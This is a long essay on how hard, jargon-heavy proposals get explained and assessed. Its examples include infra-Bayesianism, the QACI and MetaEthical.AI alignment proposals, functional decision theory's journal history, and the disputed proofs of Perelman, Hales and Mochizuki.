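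In March 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a prize for explaining infra-Bayes (*$500 Bounty/Contest*, 2023). He suspected that the theory was ordinary game theory in "unnecessarily-abstract language". In his reading, the agent plays against an adversary who chooses the worst case, and the set of distributions contains the adversary's possible moves. He wanted a translation into these terms or an explanation of where it broke down. Other people added $980 to the prize. *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes* (Wentworth, 2023) reports that no entry did exactly what he had asked, but 75 percent of the money went to David Matolcsi for a piece without mathematics that was the best conceptual explanation Wentworth had seen.

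Appel and Kosoy no longer recommend their own sequence to beginners, since its notation is obsolete and they didn't design it for teaching. They instead recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a five-part course. Gelb starts with the motivation and ordinary reinforcement learning, then spends two parts on credal sets, and doesn't introduce the theory's more exotic objects until part five.

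LessWrong's index gives the response to each introduction:

| Date | Introduction | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Shimi's summary | 61 | 0 |
| March 2021 | Filan's first interview | 35 | 12 |
| April 2022 | Filan's second interview | 25 | 10 |
| May 2022 | A blogger's elementary introduction | 41 | 3 |
| May 2022 | Larsen's distillation | 42 | 9 |
| September 2022 | Exercises | 62 | 10 |
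| September 2022 | Video series for beginners | 140 | 6 |
| April 2023 | Matolcsi's explanation | 66 | 14 |
| August 2023 | A 12,000-word "redistillation" | 29 | 22 |
| September 2023 | Another elementary introduction | 16 | 0 |
| May–December 2025 | Gelb's five parts | 16–57 each | 13 in total |

The video series has more points than the theory's own introduction, which has 111. People clearly wanted explanations, but votes don't show how many went on to learn the theory.

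### How long it took to gain independent users

The answer depends on whether users include students connected to Kosoy and people who only intend to use the theory. In February 2023, two and a half years after the first posts, the index lists a student project on quantum logic from SERI MATS, a training programme in which Kosoy mentored newcomers. In April 2023, it lists an explanation of a plan by David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who hoped to use infra-Bayesian ideas to describe uncertainty in a formal model of the world.

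Aryal and colleagues' paper of May 2026 is a clearer case. Its 15 authors, who do not include Kosoy or Appel, describe their program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The paper came out five years and nine months after the introduction, and a year after the first part of Gelb's course, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). Aryal and colleagues cite that part and a later one alongside the original posts, so the course probably helped, though a mentored research programme also gave them funding and a reason to learn the theory.

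Their results are modest. In the two-armed example, they gave the ordinary Bayesian agents extreme starting beliefs, and they acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would have chosen the same arm as theirs. In a second experiment, the better-looking arm hid a trap worth −1,000 in some worlds. They measured *regret*, which is how far a learner falls short of the best it could have done. In runs where the trap was almost always present, a Bayesian agent that started out 99 percent sure there was no trap had a median regret of about 610. The infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with accurate starting beliefs both had a median of 9.6. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had a regret of 39.6 because of its caution, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent. Still, they used the theory and reported where it does badly, which is what a difficult proposal needs.

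Kosoy and coauthors, meanwhile, have been moving towards their readers' vocabulary. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) presents credal sets as a common tool of imprecise probability. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) has "robust" in its title, a word learning theorists know, although Kosoy announced the same work on LessWrong under the older name, in *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025). Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper keeps "robust" and gives an efficient algorithm for one class of problems. The algorithm's total regret over T turns grows roughly as the square root of T, which, ignoring constants, is about 100 after 10,000 turns, or 0.01 per turn. A learning theorist can judge this result without learning what an ultracontribution is.

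### How distillation works and who pays for it

*Distillation* means rewriting someone else's difficult work so that more people can understand it. The distiller must understand the original well enough to invent new examples. After that, most of the work is deciding what to leave out and which terms to explain the rest in. Matolcsi left out the mathematics, Gelb put off the general case, and Wentworth wanted everything in the language of games.

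In their 2017 essay *Research Debt*, Chris Olah and Shan Carter argued that poor exposition, bad notation and half-digested ideas pile up in a field, and every newcomer has to struggle through them. An explainer can do the work of making an idea understandable once; otherwise each reader has to do it separately. Olah and Carter also noted that people who want to explain research for a living have no career path, because others don't see it as a real research contribution. In April 2022, less than two weeks after Demski's advertisement, Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* asked people in alignment to take up this work. The post got over 200 points.

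Money has been harder to find than agreement. One person replying to Demski thought that a few 100-hour tasks might require $50,000 to $100,000. If "a few" means three, that is about $170 to $330 an hour. Matolcsi's share of the prize was $1,110, which would pay for less than seven hours at the lower rate. Wentworth had said at the start that $500 probably wouldn't cover the effort. Another person replying to Demski pointed out that few people would take on a long, difficult project for the chance of a subjectively judged prize. They suggested paying bounties for pieces that take a week or two, then offering jobs to whoever does them well. That seems better than a contest or a single hire, because the funder sees some work before committing and the explainer doesn't risk months of unpaid work.

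Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter covered far more papers in less depth. From 2018, Shah and a few contributors summarised new alignment research, often with an opinion on it. A summary like this can't teach anyone a theory like infra-Bayesianism, but it can help them decide whether to start learning it. The newsletter had covered the early posts, and one reply to Demski offered to run a good summary of the newer results, but by then the newsletter was in a long hiatus. When it returned in July 2022, Shah told subscribers that he had been busy and a bit tired of writing it, and it soon stopped again. Distill, the journal that published Olah and Carter's essay, had gone on hiatus a year earlier, when its volunteer editors were struggling with burnout. Few people can summarise research well, and when a whole field relies on one or two of them, the summaries stop when they get tired.

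### When the explanation is wrong

People who read only an explainer's summary may learn its mistakes and never check the original. A clear, well-informed comment on Demski's advertisement nearly misled readers about what was new in infra-Bayesianism. The commenter wrote that sets of probability distributions have no good update rule, that infra-Bayesianism supplies one, and that the theory's guarantees depended on it. Kosoy replied that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993, so the main novelty lay in combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning. Kosoy also wasn't sure the rule had been necessary, because good learning algorithms seemed to matter more in practice.

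An accurate summary can also mislead. Someone reported that Kosoy had agreed in conversation that Wentworth's description of a game against an adversary basically works. But a reader who remembers only the adversary might expect an infra-Bayesian agent to always prepare for disaster. A reply under the 2020 introduction explains why it usually wouldn't. In its example, the agent gives 95 percent to an ordinary slot machine and 5 percent to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a fatal meteor strike. Every action has the same worst case under the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis changes every action's score by the same amount, and the agent plays the machine as usual.

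The risk grows when most newcomers use the same introduction, and most may now be using Gelb's. Gelb posts many of the proofs separately, so a suspicious reader can check them, but most beginners won't. Ellen's summaries of Landry's argument are riskier, because a critic who has read only a summary can't tell whether a gap is in the argument or only in the summary.

For infra-Bayesianism, the risk was worth taking. Demski was tempted to call giving up on the original posts a near-universal experience, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect explanation was usually no understanding. An author can correct a published mistake, as Kosoy did, but can't do much about readers who gave up without saying why. Explanations also prompt questions that are needed to evaluate a proposal. In a comment on Larsen's distillation, for instance, a reader asked whether infra-Bayesianism had any advantages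 over ordinary Bayesianism outside decision problems.

Explaining a theory also takes much of the same study as judging it. Matolcsi published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* in February 2023, two months before the explanation that won Wentworth's prize. Anyone who pays for a distillation could therefore also ask for an assessment at little extra cost. They would have to make clear that the assessment can be negative, since an explainer who works for a theory's supporters may be reluctant to say it isn't worth learning.

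## Establishing what the author means

People often object to a dense or idiosyncratic proposal before they know what it claims, and the author then spends the whole discussion correcting them. A careful reader can avoid much of this by first writing a restatement, in five steps:

1. List the invented terms, with the author's definition of each. The easiest to miss are ordinary words with a new meaning, such as "tame". A missed term shows up when two readers who both think they understand the proposal give different answers about the same case.
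2. Restate the main claim in standard terms. Readers tend to swap the new idea for the nearest familiar one, or to write something so vague that it would fit many other proposals. To test for this, cross out one of the author's definitions. If that makes no difference to the restatement, either the author didn't need the definition or the reader has left something out.
3. Work through the smallest example in which the proposal gives a different answer from existing theories. If the example is too simple, every theory gives the same answer and a misreading stays hidden. If it's underspecified, readers fill in the details differently and then argue about the answer when they really disagree about the set-up.
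4. Mark each important statement as a definition, a theorem, an assumption or a hope. Hopes are hard to spot in symbols, because "let A be a program that reliably does X" looks like a definition even if nobody knows how to write A. If nobody can say how to produce the thing defined, the statement is probably an assumption or a hope.
5. Ask the author to confirm or correct the result. Some authors will approve a restatement they only skimmed, and others will reject every restatement without pointing to a wrong sentence. It helps to include a specific case, because "your theory gives 4 here" is hard to approve by accident and easy to correct.

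Landry's complaint of being misread is hard to assess partly because no critic seems to have taken the fifth step.

### Tamsin Leake's QACI

QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake developed it at Orthogonal, a small research organisation, as a way to give an AI an exact mathematical goal without having to write down human values. Roughly, the AI should take the action that a particular person would have rated highest if their computer had asked them for ratings and they had had as many rounds of thinking as they needed. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, turn this into formulas. The construction goes like this:

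1. Before anyone launches the AI, the user's computer generates a long file of random data, called the question, and the user writes a file in reply. What the question contains doesn't matter. It is so long and random that it should occur almost nowhere else, so it works as an address for this user at this moment.
2. The formulas range over all the universes that a computer could simulate and search each one for the question. They do this with pairs of programs. The first program splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second puts the world back together with a different file of the same length. Simple, fast pairs count for more. Two other files, saved before and after the question, help to find the right place.
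3. The formulas replace the question with a real request, such as "return a good scoring of actions".
4. They follow the altered world forward to find the user's answer. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so a file counts only if it carries the right signature, a long code computed from the answer and the new question together.
5. They read the answer as mathematics that gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1. The answer can also call the whole procedure again with a new question, which lets the user pass notes to another version of themselves who has a fresh interval to think.
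6. They combine the scores from all the universes and locations, and the AI looks for an action with a high score.

In an invented example, Ana's screen shows the random number 7305, and a backup file contains another copy. Ana follows any request on the screen and writes "ready" if the text is nonsense. The computer signs each answer using the text on the screen. If the formulas replace the number on the screen with "What is 2 + 2?", Ana writes 4, so QACI returns 4 even though nobody ever asked Ana that. If the search finds the backup copy instead, replacing it doesn't change the screen, so Ana writes "ready" and the computer signs it using 7305. That signature doesn't match the new question, so the answer doesn't count.

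The example shows a purpose for the signing, which one reader of the formalisation couldn't see. It also suggests a possible problem. Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the answers at each location to add up to one, so that a location isn't penalised if its answer is hard to find. The backup copy has no genuine answer, but the search might still find a false one, for instance through a decoding program that computes a valid signature itself. Leake and Persson want signatures to require a lot of computation, which would give such answers very little weight, but the rescaling seems to cancel this out when there is no genuine answer to compete with. A reader could ask Leake and Persson whether something else in the formulas prevents this.

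The fourth step of the procedure also shows that QACI defines a goal exactly, but that Leake and Persson only hope the goal is a good one. Their formalisation has many definitions and no theorems. They use the word "posit" about a dozen times, for very different things. In one place they use it just to name the set of possible locations. In another they posit a program that takes any scoring of actions and tries to find an action that scores well, which assumes a solution to a large part of the alignment problem. They are open about some of their hopes. They made their signatures 2³¹ bits long, or about 270 megabytes, because this "feels" like enough, and they describe the final score as "hopefully, good". In an earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake hoped that a method for picking out the question would also pick out the answer often enough to beat the noise.

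### Which objections were about QACI

Many readers were still trying to understand the proposal and had not yet formed an objection. One asked what the letters stood for, since the formalisation doesn't explain them, and whether this was "esoteric on purpose". Another made flashcards, which someone said were easier to understand than the post. Leake also explained the plan through a story about a user and, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, through a conversation between anime characters. Under one long QACI post, a commenter summarised the plan as repeatedly asking the AI questions and improving its answers. This gets the central point wrong, because the questions go to the user. The rest of the comment called QACI promising and asked for more rigour, which could be said of almost any proposal. Other readers suspected that a language model had written the comment.

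Some common objections address claims the author didn't make. *The formal goal is a pointer* lists three objections to plans like QACI: an AI couldn't run all those simulations, technology good enough to run them could probably just upload some humans, and the goal isn't computable. These would be strong objections if the AI had to calculate the user's answer, but it only has to guess, much as a spectator can predict who will win a chess game without calculating every move. One can still reasonably worry about whether its early guesses would be good enough, and Leake accepts that the AI might become aligned only eventually. Leake also had to tell someone that plans such as QACI don't work by "detection and correction", the kind of control that Landry's argument attacks.

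Another critic objected that nobody knows how to build an AI that faithfully pursues a given formula. This is a serious problem for Orthogonal but not a flaw in QACI, because *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (2023) treats finding the goal and building an AI to pursue it as separate tasks.

Other readers did address the construction:

- Someone in the altered world might build a hostile AI that writes the answer instead of the user. Leake suggested asking a thousand copies of the user slightly different questions and comparing their answers, but admitted that a hostile AI could hack all of them.
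- Beings elsewhere in the multiverse might fake the whole situation. Leake wasn't confident of preventing this, and suggested that cryptography might help.
- The mathematics might define the wrong altered world. Leake replied that the counterfactuals "might be defined wrong", but that they wouldn't be under-defined. That is a fair distinction, though an exact definition of the wrong thing is no safer than a vague one.
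- A commenter on *All we need is a pointer* looked through Leake's index of QACI posts and found no solution to a philosophical problem that Leake had acknowledged.

The most useful exchange began with a misreading. A reader thought that one question and one answer could never teach an AI enough about a human brain. Leake explained that the AI uses the question and answer to work out which thing in the world is the user, whom it can then study in other ways, rather than to learn the user's values directly. After long conversations with Leake, the reader was mostly convinced that the plan could work. The reader then thought of a better objection, that an AI that can't be sure it has identified the right user might be too cautious ever to act. Getting from the first objection to the second took a lot of Leake's time, and a written restatement might have been faster.

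QACI doesn't seem to have progressed much beyond this. In 2023 it was Orthogonal's best candidate for a formal goal, and by 2025 the organisation had one person. Nobody seems to have published a small working version, a full outside review, or a proof that the formulas find the right user.

### June Ku's MetaEthical.AI

A program leaves less room for vagueness than a mathematical post, because a computer has to be able to run it. In 2019, June Ku released a theory of human values as code, which *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces. The program assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. For each brain, it searches for the decision procedure that matches the brain's physical processes, compresses its behaviour best and makes it look as rational as possible. It then works out what the brain's beliefs and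 desires refer to, starting from sense data. It also simulates many ways the person's values could develop and gives more weight to those that better satisfy the person's own standards for what to value. The AI's goal combines the results for everyone.

Ku wrote the program in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, and apologised for not having "at least written it in English". A compiler could check the code for bugs, and about 42 percent of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had automated tests. The program needs an infinitely powerful computer, so nobody could run it as intended.

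This precision brought little scrutiny at first. One commenter expected the code to contain functions nobody knows how to compute. Ku asked for a specific example, and the commenter quoted two comments from the main procedure, including one about mapping each brain to "its rational self's values". Ku answered by naming the data types and the function that match a brain to a decision procedure. Ku's request helped because it turned a general doubt into something a reader could check. But the discussion stopped soon afterwards. Another commenter liked the intention but didn't understand the theory specifically enough to evaluate it.

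Ku then wrote an outline in English of about 4,800 words and announced it in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. A reader commenting on the post found a mistake. The program combined people's values into a ranking of outcomes, but a ranking doesn't settle choices that involve risk. Suppose it puts A above B and B above C. If A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0, B for certain is better than a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 5 on average. If they are worth 10, 1 and 0, the ranking is the same but the coin toss is better. Ku called this a "nice catch" and agreed to rank lotteries instead of outcomes.

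An automated test would probably have missed the mistake, because the program could rank outcomes exactly as Ku intended. The reader found it by asking about a small example. Ku's precision helped, because with a vaguer theory Ku could have answered the objection by claiming to have meant lotteries all along. So code probably makes scrutiny more useful, but it also makes scrutiny less likely, especially in a language that few readers know.

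The later talk in *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart* concentrated on intuitions, and the discussion afterward was longer and more philosophical. One person asked what the algorithm would do with people whose social status depends on never changing their moral views. Another pointed out that you can't tell what a thermostat is "for" without knowing whether it's connected to a heater or an air conditioner, and argued that a brain's desires might likewise depend on the world outside it. These are good questions about the theory, but they don't test whether the code implements it correctly.

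### Functional decision theory and the philosophers

Functional decision theory (FDT) had many qualified readers, because philosophers have argued about decision theory for decades. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents it as an alternative to two established theories. In causal decision theory (CDT), agents pick the action that causes the best results. In evidential decision theory (EDT), they pick the action they would most like to learn they had taken. FDT agents treat their choice as the output of a mathematical function, and pick the output that would lead to the best results, taking into account everywhere the function is computed.

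The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either the second of two boxes or both. The first contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time put $1,000,000 in the second if they predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. People who take only the second box get $990,000 on average, and those who take both get $11,000. But the money is already in place, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the second. In another problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless.

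| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking problem |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both boxes | Smokes |
| EDT | Takes one box | Doesn't smoke |
| FDT | Takes one box | Smokes |

Yudkowsky and Soares use two calculators to explain FDT's answers. If both work properly, they must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, even if they are on opposite sides of the world. An accurate predictor is like a second calculator working out your decision, but a lesion isn't computing anything.

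Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal and later published much of the report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Schwarz recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been revised once, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz finds some of FDT's advice "insane", such as refusing to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin, but doesn't consider this a reason to reject the paper, because the arguments in published papers rarely convince Schwarz either.

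Schwarz spent much of the report working out what the theory is. Schwarz found that Yudkowsky and Soares moved between two questions: what would happen if you took one box, and what would happen if FDT's output were to take one box. These questions can have different answers. Suppose you can see that the box is empty. If you took only that box, you would get nothing, but if FDT's output were to take one box, the predictor would probably have filled it. Schwarz recommended using the second question throughout.

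The second question has its own problem, because it involves supposing that FDT has a different output. That output is a mathematical fact, so a different one is as impossible as a different answer to 6288 + 1048. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the box would be both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares had no account of how to reason about such cases, and Schwarz noted that they presented this as FDT's main open question. He also objected that they misdescribed the rival theories and never clearly said what it means for FDT to "outperform" them.

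The philosopher William MacAskill took up this last point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), quoting passages from the paper that measure success in about six different ways. Some of these measures are based on an agent's results over many repetitions, some on "fair" problems, and some on worlds the agent isn't in. MacAskill suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares were mostly asking which decision procedure is best to have, while CDT and EDT are theories of which act is right, so the theories aren't direct rivals.

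Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied that success means expected utility as judged before the agent learns which situation it is in. He agreed that the paper had "dropped the ball" by not defining fairness in a simple setting. This was the paper's main claim, and readers got a clear version of it only two years later, in a forum comment.

The clearer version shows that the two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice by what you know now or by the plan you would have made earlier, and no rewording will settle that. In MacAskill's best-known example, you can take the left box, which contains a bomb that will burn you to death, or pay $100 for the right one. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she predicted you would take the right one. An FDT agent takes the left box and dies. MacAskill thinks that someone who knows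 exactly what each option leads to should take the better one. Demski thinks the agent made an excellent bet and was unlucky. Someone who planned in advance to take the left box would save $100 almost every time, and even if they valued their life at $10 trillion, the risk would cost them only a hundred-billionth of a dollar in expectation.

Some of the other disputes came from unclear examples. A commenter told Schwarz that he was making a major mistake by claiming that FDT agents never pay a fallible blackmailer. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 and exposure would cost you $100,000. The blackmailer normally threatens only people who would pay, but there is a small probability that they threaten you regardless. If you would pay, you always lose $1, and if you wouldn't, you lose $100,000 with that small probability, so refusing is better only if the probability is below 1 in 100,000. Schwarz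 agreed that FDT agents would sometimes pay, but insisted that they wouldn't pay a reliable enough blackmailer, so both were right about different cases. Schwarz's post now describes the blackmailer as "extremely reliable". The commenter's quotation of the post doesn't include those words, so Schwarz may have added them in response.

FDT's defenders could be careless too. In a discussion of *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, one commenter listed the choices that winning agents make, then admitted they didn't know whether FDT agents would make them. Schwarz told the commenter who had raised the blackmail objection that the hubris of FDT's defenders was one reason philosophers hadn't taken up FDT.

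### The version that a journal accepted

In May 2020, the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein, an academic philosopher, and Soares, who had also co-written the rejected paper. They begin with a puzzle that decision theorists already knew. Death will come for you tomorrow in whichever city he predicted you would be in, and he is never wrong. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you value your life at $1,000.

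Levinstein and Soares work through the best answer they can find for CDT, which comes from the philosopher James Joyce. If you're 90 percent sure you'll stay, Death is probably in Damascus, so fleeing is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 1 = 899 and staying is worth only 100. But once you lean towards fleeing, Death is probably in Aleppo, and staying looks better. Your beliefs settle when you're 50.05 percent sure you'll stay, and Joyce then permits either choice. So a CDT agent will sometimes pay $1 to flee, although it will die in either city. An FDT agent sees that Death's prediction will match any choice, so it stays in Damascus and keeps the dollar.

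This paper has the same gap as the first one. In their manuscript, Levinstein and Soares write that a full version of FDT needs a theory of impossible suppositions and a way to tell when two algorithms are similar, and they leave both for later. The gap didn't prevent publication. Levinstein and Soares did fix several things Schwarz had complained about in the first paper. They write out EDT and CDT in the usual notation, answer a serious defender of CDT, and argue from cases where they expect most readers to share their intuitions.

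That suggests presentation mattered a great deal, and Schwarz thought even the rejected paper could probably have been published after more revision. But this compares only two papers, which made different arguments and probably had different referees. Schwarz puts acceptance rates at highly ranked philosophy journals below 5 percent, so a single rejection is weak evidence. Some changes that look stylistic, such as choosing a better example or answering the strongest opponent, also make an argument better, as well as more familiar to referees.

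Publication didn't persuade many people. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a hostile essay, claims that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. It originally made an exception for Levinstein, but its author corrected this after learning that Levinstein doesn't accept FDT either. The claim isn't based on a survey. Still, if vocabulary had been the main obstacle, the journal version should have persuaded at least a few people.

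*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, published in July 2026, is a more radical rewording. It keeps almost all of FDT's advice but drops the claim that the resulting choices are rational. Instead, it argues that people should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. This makes it much easier to see why someone might refuse to pay a blackmailer. But the person facing the bomb still has to burn to death, which the essay concedes remains counterintuitive.

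The journal paper did help give specialists a well-defined problem. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek (2024) cites both FDT papers' admission that they lack a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions. Kocurek sets aside FDT's counterintuitive advice and works on that problem instead.

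## How mathematicians judge proofs that few can follow

Critics and defenders of functional decision theory still disagree about what it would mean for the theory to succeed. Mathematicians rarely have this problem, because a proof either establishes its theorem or it doesn't. They also usually agree quickly on whether a proof has a mistake. A commenter on Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025) had pointed out eight to ten mistaken proofs in ten years. The authors typically thought for a couple of days that the commenter had misunderstood, then agreed that there was a gap. But hardly anyone can check the longest or strangest proofs, and even mathematicians may need years to reach a verdict on them.

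### Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

The Poincaré conjecture, from 1904, is about three-dimensional spaces that are finite and have no edge. If every loop in such a space can be shrunk to a point, then according to the conjecture the space can be stretched into a three-dimensional sphere. In November 2002, Grigori Perelman posted the first of three papers that proved this, along with a more general conjecture by the geometer William Thurston. The three papers total only 68 pages.

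Perelman used Ricci flow, a process that Richard Hamilton had introduced 20 years earlier for smoothing a space's shape. A round three-dimensional sphere shrinks under this flow, with the square of its radius falling by 4 per unit of time, so a sphere that starts with radius 2 vanishes at time 1. A lumpier space can pinch into thin necks, where the flow breaks down. Perelman showed how to cut each neck, cap the ends and continue the flow, with only finitely many cuts in any finite time. If every loop in the original space shrinks to a point, all the pieces eventually vanish, and tracing the steps backwards shows that the space was a sphere.

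Perelman left out many details, but specialists had good reason to supply them. The mathematician Terence Tao later pointed out that Perelman had a promising new way of looking at Ricci flow within the first five pages. By the seventh, he had used it to prove that the flow has no "breathers", shapes that keep returning to an earlier form. This result fell far short of proving the Poincaré conjecture, but it was new and a specialist could check it quickly. Perelman also used terms that Hamilton's followers already knew, so the papers were dense but not very idiosyncratic.

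Perelman lectured on the proof in the United States in 2003 and answered questions, but left others to write out the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott took about 200 pages, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu over 300, and John Morgan and Gang Tian almost 500. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but all of them could be repaired with Perelman's own methods. By the summer of 2006, all three versions were out and geometers accepted the proof.

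### Hales and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74 percent of space, the density achieved by stacking them the way grocers stack oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof he had completed with Samuel Ferguson. It reduces the problem to about 5,000 finite arrangements, and computers solved about 100,000 optimisation problems to rule out any that might do better. The proof consisted of 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

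The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 2003, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that they never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal still published a shortened version in 2005.

Hales had already started on a formal proof that proof assistants could check, expecting it to take 20 person-years. He and 21 collaborators finished it in August 2014, 16 years after he announced the original proof. The referees had understood the ideas well enough to know exactly what they hadn't checked, so more labour could settle whether the proof was correct.

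### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor where a + b = c. Multiply together all the primes that divide a, b or c, using each only once, and you get their *radical*. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the radical is 30. A radical so far below c is unusual, and occurs here because 125 and 128 are high powers of small primes. The conjecture is that if you raise the radical to any fixed power above 1, c exceeds the result in only finitely many cases. With a power of 1.1, 30 becomes about 42, so 3 + 125 = 128 is one of these exceptions. The sum 5 + 27 = 32 has the same radical but isn't an exception, because 32 is less than 42.

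In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) posted four preprints, about 500 pages long altogether, that he said proved the abc conjecture. They set out what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) and rely on many of his earlier papers. The theory has its own vocabulary, including "Hodge theaters", "prime-strips" and "log-theta-lattices".

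*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified picture of the strategy. Raising numbers to a power preserves multiplication but not addition. For example, 3² × 5² equals 15², but 3² + 5² is 34 and 8² is 64. Mochizuki uses such a power to glue together two copies of a number system, so their multiplication matches but their addition doesn't. He then tries to recover enough of the addition on both sides to compare sizes. He measures size by *height*, which is roughly a logarithm, so raising a number to the Nth power multiplies its height by N.

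Mochizuki makes the surprising claim that the height h and N × h differ only by a small error. Suppose N is 4 and the error is at most 6. Then 4h − h is at most 6, so h is at most 2. A proof of abc needs a limit like this on the height.

Mathematicians organised several workshops to learn the theory. At one in Oxford in 2015, many arithmetic geometers who were new to it read and presented Mochizuki's earlier papers. The number theorist Kiran Kedlaya recalls in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that the workshop was enlightening but didn't lead to a breakthrough in the community's understanding. Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, puts much of the blame on the people explaining the theory. Joshi writes in *The status of the Scholze-Stix Report* (2024) that neither Mochizuki nor his experts could give satisfactory answers or examples.

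### The step that Scholze and Stix disputed

In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze was already one of the leading arithmetic geometers and won a Fields Medal that August. Scholze and Stix's July report, *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), concludes that "there is no proof" and that small changes won't rescue the strategy.

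They object to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, which is an inequality. Let Q be a quantity that grows with the size of a, b and c, and D one that grows with the primes dividing them. To prove abc, Mochizuki has to show that D limits Q. In simplified form, the corollary is that −Q is no greater than the average of jD − j²Q, where j takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on up to some limit. If the limit is 3, the average is 2D − 4.67Q. Then:

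- −Q ≤ 2D − 4.67Q, so 3.67Q ≤ 2D, and Q is at most about 0.55D.

This is the kind of limit Mochizuki needs. But Scholze and Stix argue that his reasoning only supports the inequality without the factor j². The average is then 2D − Q:

- −Q ≤ 2D − Q, so 0 ≤ 2D.

That is true, but it puts no limit on Q at all.

The factor matters because Mochizuki measures sizes in several copies of the same object and has to convert between their scales. Scholze and Stix found that following the conversions around a loop multiplies the original size by j². Loosely, this is like changing dollars into yen, yen into euros and euros back into dollars, and ending up with four times as much money. One of the exchange rates must be wrong, and correcting it removes the profit.

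They also couldn't see why the theory needed so many copies. Mochizuki's own theorems imply that choosing a Hodge theater amounts to choosing a copy of the curve he started with.

Mochizuki answered that Scholze and Stix had oversimplified the theory by treating copies as identical when the argument requires them to stay distinct. In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (Mochizuki, 2021), he calls such critics the "redundant copies school". Scholze and Stix had expected this answer. They reported that in Kyoto Mochizuki had accepted some of their simplifications but could not convince them that the others were illegitimate.

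Keeping copies apart can be sensible. If you glue two discs together along their edges, you get a sphere, so the second disc isn't redundant. Critics doubt that the separate copies can tell us anything about the original numbers. Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory*, by someone who visited Mochizuki several times and came to agree with Scholze and Stix, compares the labels to marking 2 + 2 with one symbol and 5 with another. You can then write that the two are equal without anyone evaluating the equation, even though it is false.

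### Publication, a third position and a prize

RIMS announced in April 2020 that its own journal would publish the papers, and they appeared in March 2021, by then about 720 pages long. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. Mathematicians would normally take a journal's acceptance as a judgment that a proof is correct, but this acceptance changed few minds. Woit's *Latest on abc* (2020) quotes Kedlaya as saying there had "not been much change in the community opinion since 2018". Woit's *ABC is Still a Conjecture* (2021) described the proof's remaining supporters as a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham.

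Joshi thinks that Mochizuki and his critics, Scholze and Stix, are both wrong. Mochizuki's proof needs many distinct versions of a certain arithmetic structure. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that Mochizuki's method doesn't show that more than one exists, and that Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that distinct versions can't exist. Joshi claims to have constructed them and completed the proof. Mochizuki and Scholze both reject this, and all the experts Woit asked were pessimistic. Woit doesn't want to discuss Joshi's proof further until another expert has gone through it, is convinced, and can explain it to others. That's a good test for any difficult theory, because it requires someone other than the author to understand it.

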